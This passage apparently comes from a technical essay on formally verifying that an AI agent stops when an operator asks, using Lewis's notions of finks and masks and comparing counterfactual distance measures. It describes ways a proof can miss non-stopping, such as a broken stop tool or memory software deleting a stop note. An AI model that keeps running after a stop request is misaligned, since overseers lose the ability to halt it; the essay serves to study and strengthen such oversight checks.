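A broken stop tool is a mask, and a proof doesn't account for masks that aren't in the model. If our transition system ended when the agent issued a stop command, we could prove that the blocked agent from earlier would accept, although its process would keep running. Adding the tool to the model fixes this, but it also affects agents whose tools work today. If the property is that the agent's process ends, even an agent that never refuses would fail at a radius of 2, because a run with a crashed tool and a request differs from w0 in two events.

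Finks are easier to miss. If an engineer treats the note about stopping mid-task as a fixed part of the agent, she can prove that the agent stops in w3, even though the request would make the memory software delete the note. She has shown that the agent has the disposition in Lewis's sense, but not that it would stop if asked. The model should therefore include everything that a request would alter. Each addition can double the number of states, so the models that are easiest to verify often leave out finks and masks.

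The proof also assumes a particular distance. Parreaux and colleagues give an example where prefix and Hamming distance lead to opposite verdicts, and they leave the question of which distance suits which situation to future experiments. Meanwhile, we can use Lewis's method and test a distance by running the checker on counterfactuals whose truth values we already know. For example, if we hold the past fixed, it is true that the agent would still have had no fault if an operator had asked at noon. The distance that counts the outcome makes this false, because w2 ties for closest, so we would find the mistake before relying on any proof that used that distance.
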